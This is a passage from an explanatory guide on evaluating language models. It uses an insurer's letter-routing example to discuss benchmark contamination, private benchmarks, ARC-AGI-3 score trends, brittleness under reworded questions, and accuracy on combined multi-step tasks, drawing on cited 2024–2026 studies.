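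Suppose the insurer writes 200 new letters, each matched to an old one.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old letter right | 30 | 18 |
| Only the new letter right | 10 | 12 |
| Fall in accuracy | 10 points | 3 points |
| 95% interval for the fall | 4 to 16 points | −2 to 8 points |

The small model has clearly lost accuracy, while the large model's fall could be chance. The evidence is weaker that the small model depends more than the large one on familiar letters. The two falls differ by 7 points, but if the errors in them are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 15, which includes zero. The insurer would need more pairs to be confident that the models differ.

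### A test of 16 models

VeRA generates new questions automatically. GPT-5 turns each original problem into a template with gaps, a program that chooses valid values for the gaps, and a program that calculates the answer. For example, the original question might be "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain?" The template replaces the numbers with n and k and allows different names. One program picks whole numbers so that 0 < k < n < 100, and the other returns n − k. After that, each new question only requires running the programs once.

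The same approach works for AIME, the American contest described earlier. In one problem from 2024, the circle around a triangle has radius 13 and the circle inside it has radius 6. Given a condition about the circles' centres, the solver must find the product of two sides, which is six times the product of the radii, or 468. One new version is in Spanish and uses radii of 89 and 22, so the answer is 11,748.

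Several checks screen out bad questions. The answer program must give the known answer when run on the original values, and a language model reads each new question for contradictions and ambiguity. If a check fails, GPT-5 revises its work, making up to 20 attempts per problem. For the harder benchmarks, six auditors with doctorates in science or mathematics also solved the questions without seeing the code. They accepted all 220, of which 209 were new and 11 repeated the original because GPT-5 had failed to produce a valid template. Writing the programs cost about $100 for all 1,319 GSM8K problems and about $11 for each AIME problem.

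Cheng and colleagues tested 16 frontier models on old and new questions, with five attempts at each question. Beyond-AIME, in the table, contains problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME, but far fewer people use it.

| Benchmark | Original questions | New questions | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 points | −0.9 to +1.6 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | −3.0 to +0.9 |
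| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | −9.8 to −4.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | −17.0 to −11.4 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME contests. MiniMax M2 lost the most on AIME 2024, falling from 84.7% to 55.7%. GLM-4.6 fell from joint fourth place to twelfth. But MiniMax M2 scored slightly higher on the new GSM8K questions, so a test that is easy for a model can fail to reveal that the model depends on familiar questions.

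### Were the new questions simply harder?

Cheng and colleagues give several reasons to think that the generating process did not make the questions harder. If it had, the score on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too, because its questions are just as difficult and went through the same process. That score barely moved, even allowing for the 11 repeated questions. The process also changed the two AIME contests by similar amounts, averaging 0.28 for 2024 and 0.30 for 2025 on a scale that combines changes to numbers and to text. Yet the score fell twice as much on the 2024 contest, which had been in circulation longer. The fall was also larger for 2024 when other models wrote the new versions. With Gemini 3 Pro, scores fell 12.8 points for 2024 and 6.9 for 2025, and with Claude Opus 4.6 they fell 15.1 and 6.3.

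These controls are good, but they leave some doubt about the size of the effect, because the amount of editing doesn't measure difficulty. One original problem asks about colouring the corners of an octagon, and its solution considers cases with up to four corners of one colour. The new version uses a 12-sided polygon and needs cases up to six. Gemini 3 Pro solved the octagon problem but missed the case with five corners in the new version. It may have relied on the familiar solution, or it may have failed because the new problem is longer.

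The intervals in the table also show only how much the fall varied between models. They leave out the uncertainty from having just 30 problems a year, so some of the difference between 2024 and 2025 may come from which problems those contests happened to contain.

Average accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions mentioned earlier, was 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the new versions. This result fits the explanation less well, because GPQA Diamond is also widely used and a similar fall might be expected. Cheng and colleagues do not use it as a control because language models, not a program, checked its answers, and because the new versions kept the multiple-choice format.

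Scores on GSM8K may have stayed the same because two effects cancelled out. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the original problems but only 10 of the new versions, which suggests that rewriting removed some faulty questions. This could have raised scores enough to hide a drop of about a point caused by unfamiliar questions.

Familiarity with the questions is still the best explanation for most of the AIME result. Cheng and colleagues propose a more decisive test, which would use an older contest and one published after every model's training ended. If familiarity is the cause, new versions of the questions should lower scores only on the older contest. The test they ran compared frontier models with each other, so it can't show whether small models depend more on familiar questions. But its result means that an evaluator should check both the large model and the small one for familiarity.

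### Public and private benchmarks

An evaluator who cannot write new questions can compare models on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. The comparison of open and closed models mentioned earlier, published in May 2026, used nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

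To measure the delay, the analysts set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, so each counted as a gap of 4.3 months. The results use about 110 such gaps. The figures therefore show how old the closed models are that the best open models now match, and closed models may have moved further ahead since. Epoch AI's combined index of model ability gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, at the lower end of the range of public estimates.

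The extra delay on private benchmarks is what one would expect if developers of open models train more towards public tests. But the two groups of benchmarks differ in other ways:

- All three benchmarks in the reasoning category, where open models were furthest behind, are private. The subject may matter as much as the secrecy.
- Some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the private questions. Faulty hosting can lower a model's score.
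- Not all the private benchmarks are fully private. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, for instance, which could have raised closed models' scores early.
- Few benchmarks had tested every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which gaps were reliable enough to include, and the analysts overruled it in several cases.

The first three would all make the private gap look larger, so training towards public tests may explain only part of the difference. Lambert thinks the leading Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American developers of closed models do. But he considers the Chinese models strong, and calls it naive to say that the focus on benchmarks is the only reason they appear to keep up.

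None of this is evidence about size, because open models can be enormous. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### How long a new test stays new

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games designed to be unlike anything a model has encountered. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, launched it in March 2026. At launch, people could solve every game. The best frontier model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

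The scoring makes early results look especially low. For each level, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Even so, scores rose a great deal over the following months.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's settings |
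|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The last two columns differ mainly in what the model can remember between moves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, while OpenAI's settings kept that reasoning and summarised older material when it grew too long. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other setup also preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize lists the 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart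 But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

François Chollet, who devised the test, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for this benchmark. The distinction matters because, with a hand-designed setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew about and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An evaluator comparing results from different months should use the same column throughout, since switching columns would make GPT-5.6 Sol seem to have improved fivefold when the model had not changed.

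Scores rose steeply within each column, so memory settings do not explain the whole increase. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also raises the possibility that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles without using the scored ones, since it was the first of these models developed after the test's format became public.

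Results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, fit that suggestion. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results cannot establish what Anthropic trained Opus 5 on, and better reasoning and more practice may both have contributed to its improvement.

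Smaller and cheaper models have not kept pace. In November, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, and at 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest. Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model, scored 98.5% and 97.72%. An evaluator who used only the oldest version would think the two models were fairly close. The newest version also uses games instead of fixed puzzles, and different setups may account for part of the gap. A low score for a general model does not mean that only the largest systems can do the task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs reached 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the foundation's 2026 contest with an open-source system that runs offline.

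Keeping questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train models on the format once they know it. Even if the insurer generated fresh letters from the same templates every month, it could still be testing a type of letter that its supplier has trained for. It should also record when each test was written, hold some letters back for later models, and add types of letter that no supplier has seen.

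## Rewording and reformatting the questions

To test whether a model depends on a benchmark's usual style, an evaluator can keep a question's meaning and change its form, for example by swapping in synonyms, adding typing errors or lengthening an answer option. New questions in the same style cannot show this dependence. Researchers call these controlled changes perturbations, and they either preserve the correct answer or change it in a known way. Similar variation is common in everyday use, where customers may describe the same problem differently.

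### Making and checking the versions

The insurer could take 200 of its letters and make four more versions of each, copying what its customers really do: one paraphrased, one full of typing errors, one with the paragraphs in a different order and one with stray symbols from an email program. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a set of tests developed mainly at Meta, use four groups of changes:

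- damaged words (typing errors, missing small words, split or merged words, extra spaces)
- padding, meaning five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question
- added text, such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases.

Using several kinds of change to the questions is safer than relying on a few. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different changes act largely as interchangeable noise, which would make a few kinds enough, but the results below include some clear exceptions.

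People then need to check that each new version has the same answer and still contains everything needed to reach it. Romanou and colleagues had three experts check 35 examples of each of the four riskiest changes on each benchmark. A language model checked 2,400 examples and found only five faults. For instance, splitting a phrase such as "greater than" could change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" could make a quantity ambiguous.

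Replacing words with synonyms is riskier. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) told a language model to replace words but keep specialist terms. It still changed "Hierarchy of needs", the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, to "Ladder of necessities", which might also make a student who had learned the theory by name hesitate.

Even a harmless change to a question can make a model answer it wrongly. Romanou and colleagues damaged words in the prompts of HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for working programs. Models copied errors such as "numbe r" into their code, which stopped it from running. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 47.6% to 1.8%, but this drop is weak evidence of how well it can program.

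After running every model on every version under the same conditions, the evaluator reports the mean score, the spread between versions and the worst case. Two measures of the worst case are useful, the lowest score on any one version and the share of questions the model gets right in every version. This share falls as the number of versions grows, even if wording has no effect. A model that answers correctly 95% of the time, with random errors, will get only 77% of questions right five times out of five. Each model therefore needs the same number of versions, and five runs of the original wording give a baseline for five versions. Extra versions, like repeated runs, cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 200 letters.

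### Separating hard questions from sensitivity to wording

Suppose two models each answer ten questions in five wordings, and each gets 40 of the 50 answers right. Model A fails the same two questions in every wording. Model B fails each question in exactly one of the five wordings, and gets two questions wrong in each wording.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 80% | 80% |
| Lowest score on any wording | 80% | 80% |
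| Questions right in all five wordings | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Brittleness score | 0 | 1 |

The last row uses the measure that Romanou and colleagues propose. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings in which the model gets question i right, and let p̄ be the average of these shares. Because each answer counts as 1 or 0, the variance of all the answers is p̄(1 − p̄), and it splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

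The first part is large when some questions are consistently harder for the model than others. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in some wordings and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

Both models have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. For model A, pᵢ is 1 for eight questions and 0 for two, so pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is always zero and the brittleness score is 0. For model B, pᵢ is 0.8 for every question, so the first part is zero and the brittleness score is 1.

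If the insurer can recognise the kinds of letter that model A gets wrong, it can send them to a clerk. It cannot do this with model B, which might fail on any letter. Comparing the scores for the five wordings would not reveal this difference, because both models score 80% on all of them.

A model can have a high brittleness score and still make few errors. Suppose a third model answers 100 questions in five wordings and makes five errors, each on a different question. It is right 99% of the time, but its brittleness score is 0.81, because it answers each of those five questions correctly in the other four wordings. A model that guessed at random would also have a high score, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

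In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. The share was similar for small and large open models. Wording accounted for over half the variance on MMLU and GPQA. The researchers attribute this to models being similarly competent on these tests, so that they now differ mainly in how robust they are to wording. Guessing on the hardest questions could also explain the high share.

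The researchers ran each version once, so the part attributed to wording also includes any variation between repeated runs and is an upper limit on wording's effect. An evaluator who runs each version several times can estimate that variation and subtract it. Harsher changes also raise the brittleness score, so scores from different sets of changes are not comparable.

### Results by model size

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of changes, the table gives the loss from the most damaging change in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks. The last column is the mean of the four groups.

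| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

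The eighth model, Llama 3.3 70B, lost 4.2 points on average.

These results only partly support the claim that small models are more brittle. Llama 3.1 8B lost twice as much as the 70B model of the same generation, and Qwen 32B lost less than the smaller Qwen models. But Qwen 8B and GPT-5 both lost more than Qwen 4B. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so its result may not reflect its best performance.

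The type of change matters as much as model size. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest average loss because of padding and added text. Damaged words lowered its score about as much as GPT-5's, and only 2.3 points more than Llama 3.1 70B's. With only six benchmarks, that small difference is uncertain. The 95% interval for the loss from damaged words is 5.0 to 17.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. The damage was also more severe than in most customers' letters, since each word had a 50% chance of being selected for typing errors.

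Some of the drop in scores from padding may reflect answer formatting rather than understanding. Putting quotation marks around the question cut Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 43.5% to 21.9%, roughly what guessing would give. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the score with quotation marks was only 10.7%. The marking program accepted only an option inside a special answer tag, and because this score is below what guessing would give, many answers were probably missing or in the wrong format. Such a failure would still matter to a company whose software needs answers in a fixed format, but it doesn't show that the model could no longer answer the question.

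Large models also had weaknesses. Padding cut Qwen 32B's score on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, from 65.1% to 20.5%. Reasoning before answering helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. The three most damaging word-level changes lowered its score by 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

These losses are large enough to affect which model an evaluator would choose. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Combining changes caused larger losses. Pairs of changes lowered Qwen 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, depending on which change came first.

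### Longer options, new names and synonyms

The clearest evidence for a size effect comes from a simple change to multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) added harmless detail to one of the options. In a question about the capital of France, for example, they might add a remark about Berlin's culture to the "Berlin" option and leave "Paris" unchanged. They checked 100 rewritten examples by hand and found a problem in only one.

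Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 60.3% on the original MMLU questions. Its score fell to 36.3% when a wrong option was longer and rose to 89.0% when the correct option was longer. Both changes are signs of brittleness, because the model tended to choose the longer option whether or not it was correct. The two altered scores average 62.7%, close to the original, so an evaluator who reported only that average would have missed the effect.

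In a second test, Zhao and colleagues replaced names and other irrelevant nouns in GSM8K problems. The table shows how many points each model lost.

| Model | Wrong option lengthened (MMLU) | Nouns replaced (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.9 | 7.2 |
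| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 7.2 |

Within each family, the smaller models' scores fell more when a wrong option was longer. This pattern did not hold with new nouns, where the scores of the 72B and 70B models fell more than those of the smaller models in their families. All of these models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

Kostić and colleagues appear to have found the opposite of the usual claim. They tested 23 models, from 0.27B to 235B parameters, on questions reworded with synonyms. On MMLU, larger models lost more points, with a correlation of 0.84 between the loss and the logarithm of the model's size. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would be none.)

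Much of this correlation comes from models that started near or below the 25% that guessing gives on MMLU, so their scores had little room to fall. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions and lost 0.9 points, while the smallest model started at 13.3% and slightly improved. The 18 models that started above 60% all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, with Qwen3 4B losing 9.7 and Qwen3 235B losing 9.4. A fair comparison has to allow for the different starting scores. Damaged terms such as "Ladder of necessities" may add to the effect, because only a model that knew the original term can lose marks when it disappears.

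On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose fewer points. The correlation between model size and points lost was −0.47 on SQuAD, which tests whether models can find answers in a passage, and −0.67 on AMEGA, which scores free-form answers to clinical questions against medical guidelines. The average loss on AMEGA was small, at 1.25 points out of 50. On all three tests, changing the grammar while keeping the words lowered scores less than substituting synonyms did. On MMLU, the average drop was 1.6 points for grammar changes and 7.7 for synonyms.

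Training data may explain some differences better than size does. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) added typing errors to questions for open models of 1B to 14B parameters and found no clear link between size and robustness. Phi-3.5-mini lost the most on MMLU (10.6 points), and Phi-4, the largest model in the study at 14B, lost the most on MUSR, a test of reasoning about stories (9.8 points). Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models' synthetic and filtered training text contained too few mistakes to prepare them for noisy writing. They did not test this by training one model on clean text and another on noisy text, but their explanation would fit Goedecke's criticism of the same family.

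### The Alice in Wonderland problems

A perturbation can also change the numbers in a question, as long as the evaluator recalculates the answer. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this with a simple puzzle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

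The researchers used four pairs of small numbers and tested each model on each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair and almost always wrong with another, although both require the same reasoning. This pattern held when they changed the instructions around the puzzle.

They also ruled out some simple explanations by asking easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original puzzle mostly answered these correctly with every pair of numbers. These models could therefore read the numbers, add them and follow the family relationships, but they were unreliable at combining these steps.

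A version about friends instead of siblings gave the following results for reasoning models. MATH-500 is a set of 500 much harder competition problems.

| Model | Size | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 7B | 92.8% | 10.7% |
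| OpenThoughts3-7B | 7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The three small models score about 90% on MATH-500 but 15% or less on the puzzle, as critics of small models would predict. However, the worst and best results both come from 32B models. Because these two models are the same size, the likely cause of the difference between them is their training.

Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples made from the original puzzle. Its score rose from nearly zero to nearly 100% on most number pairs, but it still did badly on a closely related version that mentioned both Alice and her brother Bob. An evaluator who tested it only with new numbers would have concluded that it had learned to solve the problem.

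The puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning, and most versions use only four to six sets of numbers. The researchers call this lack of variety a key limitation. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Even among these, o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the later puzzles, and their scores varied little between number pairs, though they may have seen similar puzzles in training.

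A broader test of the same idea gave mixed results. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, changed the numbers in many arithmetic problems while keeping the calculation the same. Three models of 31B to 120B parameters lost 12 to 26 points on GSM8K but very little on two sets of shorter, more regular problems. However, the researchers altered only problems that a model had already solved. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky, so the models might have lost some of these points just by answering the original questions again. Cheng and colleagues tested new versions of the whole GSM8K test set and found no overall fall in scores.

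### How the test can mislead

Paraphrases from a language model may be easier than the originals. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, GPT-4o's paraphrases barely lowered most models' scores, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored about 2 to 3 points higher on them. Models may cope well with rewording, or GPT-4o may have replaced awkward human phrasing with the standard language that models handle best. The insurer can avoid this doubt by asking people to reword the letters, or by using different customers' descriptions of the same kind of problem.

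Rigid marking can make a model look more brittle than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation between instructions was 28 points, but only half a point when another language model judged whether Gemma's written answers were correct. A carefully designed marking program worked about as well as the judge on mathematics questions, because it recognised different ways of writing the same answer.

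Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from marking, but their data show that some of it is real. When people marked a sample of the answers, 27% of questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 sets of instructions and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, that share was 48%. The average score can therefore stay nearly constant while individual answers change, as with model B.

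A language model used as a judge can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two responses, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini's usual choice changed on 2 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 3 of 10. Ten questions are very few, and choosing between two responses is probably harder than comparing an answer with a known solution. Still, *JudgeSense* (2026) reasonably argues that evaluators should measure a judge's sensitivity instead of assuming it has none. Marking a sample by hand is one way to do this.

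The hardest problem to notice is a score that is stable for the wrong reason. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed words that a person would need to answer questions in MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their lead over guessing when every noun was missing. On ANLI, a similar test whose writers had tried to fool strong models, the models kept 14% to 29%.

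The likely reason is that MNLI contains shortcuts. Its writers often used words such as "not" or "never" in contradictions, so a model can do fairly well by looking for those words, which remain when the nouns are removed. Models could instead have memorised the questions. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new sentence pairs from text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Some were in MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs. When the researchers removed everything except nouns and verbs, including words such as "not", all seven models they tested kept more of their lead on the other pairs. Only one person checked the label on most of the new pairs, but memorisation can't easily explain such a consistent pattern.

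Size made little difference here. OLMo 3 7B and 32B, which were trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% of their lead on MNLI, and 14% and 19% on ANLI. Both models would therefore look robust if tested only on MNLI and brittle if tested only on ANLI.

Ordinary rewording can also leave shortcuts in place. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore recommend also testing whether the model can find the answer from only part of the input. The insurer could give the model only the subject line of each letter. If the model still sends most letters to the right department, rewording the body is a poor test of whether it understands them. The insurer would then need letters whose subject lines are missing or misleading.

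## Testing longer and combined tasks, and abilities said to need scale

An executor's letter about two policies may be unusual only because it contains two requests. A model that handles each request well on its own can still fail on the letter. Rewording ordinary letters would not reveal this, so the evaluator has to combine familiar tasks or make them longer. Any model's accuracy will then fall, because more steps give it more chances to go wrong, so the evaluator needs to know how large a fall to expect.

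### What a combined task should score

If a task has k steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pᵏ. Two steps at 90% accuracy each should give 81%. If the observed score is 60%, the 21-point gap comes from combining the steps. When steps differ in difficulty, their accuracies multiply in the same way. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) gives the example of two independent questions with accuracies of 80% and 70%, where a model should get both right 56% of the time.

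Errors are often related, which changes the expected score. If the model fails each of two steps 10% of the time, it completes between 80% of the tasks (when the two failures never coincide) and 90% (when they always do). A score of 60% is below that range, so the model must be less accurate at the steps when they are combined.

The insurer could join 200 pairs of ordinary letters and require the model to name both departments. The small model gets 96% of single letters right, so it should get 92% of the pairs. The large model, at 95%, should get 90%. If they score 75% and 88%, combining the letters has put the small model 17 points below its expected score and the large model 2 points below.

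The formula also shows how much a small difference in accuracy can matter. Solving pᵏ = s for k gives k = ln s / ln p, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this the horizon length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For a success rate of 50%, a model with 98% accuracy per step can complete about 34 steps, and one with 99% can complete about 69. A benchmark of 1,000 single questions can barely detect that one-point difference. Both models follow the same formula, so the weaker one is no more brittle, but it can only handle tasks about half as long.

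### Chained arithmetic problems

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, made 1,200 pairs of school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The answer to the first problem, X, replaces a number in the second. In one pair, X is the number of female unicorns in Scotland, which is 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker is X cubic inches and Timothy's is eight times as big, so the final answer, the size of Timothy's locker, is 48 cubic inches.

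They measured each model's accuracy on the first problems alone (S₁), on the second problems alone with X filled in (S₂), and on the pairs. The "reasoning gap" is the score on the pairs minus S₁ × S₂. Most models had a gap, and in each of four families, the cheaper model's gap was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive model's. GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on the original problems, so the benchmark scores barely showed this difference.

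Small models had large gaps in this test, even when they were trained specially for mathematics. The specialised models' gaps were about as large as those of general models of similar size. Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved over 80% of the problems in MATH, a set of much harder competition questions, but under 60% of the arithmetic pairs. The 72B version did much better on the pairs, although the two versions scored nearly the same on GSM8K.

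Hosseini and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions. Its scores on single problems and on pairs of problems both rose for the first 100 training steps. By 400 steps, its score on single problems had risen further, but its score on pairs had fallen.

The study gives three findings about the cause:

- Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because most models did about as well on the altered second problems as on the originals.
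- Some models made more mistakes on the first problem when a second one followed it, overlooking words such as "each" or "per month".
- Even after solving the first problem, many models failed second problems that they could solve alone. They did much better when both problems were in the prompt but the second didn't depend on the first, so the difficulty was mainly in using the earlier answer.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the loss more directly. They asked models for single facts, such as a book's author and that author's birth year, and then for the author's birth year given only the book. The gap is how often a model that knows both facts gets the combined question wrong. It fell from 72% for Llama 3 1B to 39% for Llama 3 405B, which did no better than the 70B model. These models had to answer immediately. OpenAI's reasoning model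 o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that does not reason first.

### What later models do

Many 2026 models solve school arithmetic almost perfectly, so *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines programming tasks instead. In one of its tests, the model must fix all the bugs in an old version of a real program. There are several, each in the same file as at least one other, and the model isn't told how many. The table compares the results with pᴺ, where p is the model's success rate on one bug and N is the number of bugs.

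| Model | One bug | Two bugs (expected) | Three bugs (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% (18.9%) | 6.5% (8.2%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% (67.2%) | 43.5% (55.1%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 86.5% (100%) | 78.6% (100%) |

Fang and colleagues conclude that independent failures explain the small model's decline but not that of the two strong models. On tasks with three bugs, the small model scores less than 2 points below expectation, while GPT-5.6-Sol scores 21 below. But the small model's expected score was only 8.2%, so it could not have fallen 21 points short. All three models achieved about 79% of their expected score. The small model also solved only 11 of 168 tasks, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. This test can't show whether the small model is better or worse at combining repairs than the strong models.

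Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on its own successful repairs of single bugs, which raised its success on new single bugs from 44.6% to 63.4%. If it fixed each bug independently at that rate, it would succeed on about 25% of tasks with three bugs, but it managed only 8.7%. Adding tasks with two and three bugs to the training raised this to 12.5%, still far below the expected 30%. With two bugs, however, the trained model did slightly better than this calculation predicts. Each level uses different bugs, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these results.

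The strong models had larger losses when completing proofs that programs are correct. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 94% of single functions but 35% of chains of three, compared with the 83% the formula gives. None of the models completed a chain of ten. Qwen3.5-9B completed 12% of single functions and no chains, which reflects its ability to write proofs more than its ability to combine them.

Some apparent failures of reasoning come from limits on time or length. On a test of judging how a program's running time grows with its input, Qwen3.5-9B scored 53.8% on single programs but only 3.8% on chains of two. Almost all its failures on the chains were timeouts. The same budget had been enough for single programs, and the frontier models stayed within it at every level.

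Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) may have met a similar problem in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* They gave eight reasoning models, from 1.5B to 120B, pairs of unrelated questions from MATH-500. On average, the models answered both correctly in only 8.2% of single attempts. Several of the smaller models solve about 90% of these questions alone in other tests, which would suggest about 81% for pairs. But each pair had to fit within 10,240 tokens, the limit the researchers otherwise allowed for one question, and the prompts lacked the formatting these models normally receive. The drop is weak evidence about reasoning until someone repeats the test with a higher token limit.

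With up to 128 attempts per pair, the average share of pairs solved at least once rose to 33.3%. An evaluator who allows several attempts must count a pair as solved only if both answers are right in the same attempt. If a model solves each question half the time, two attempts give it a 56% chance of solving both questions across the attempts, but only a 44% chance of solving both in the same attempt.

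### Longer chains of simple steps

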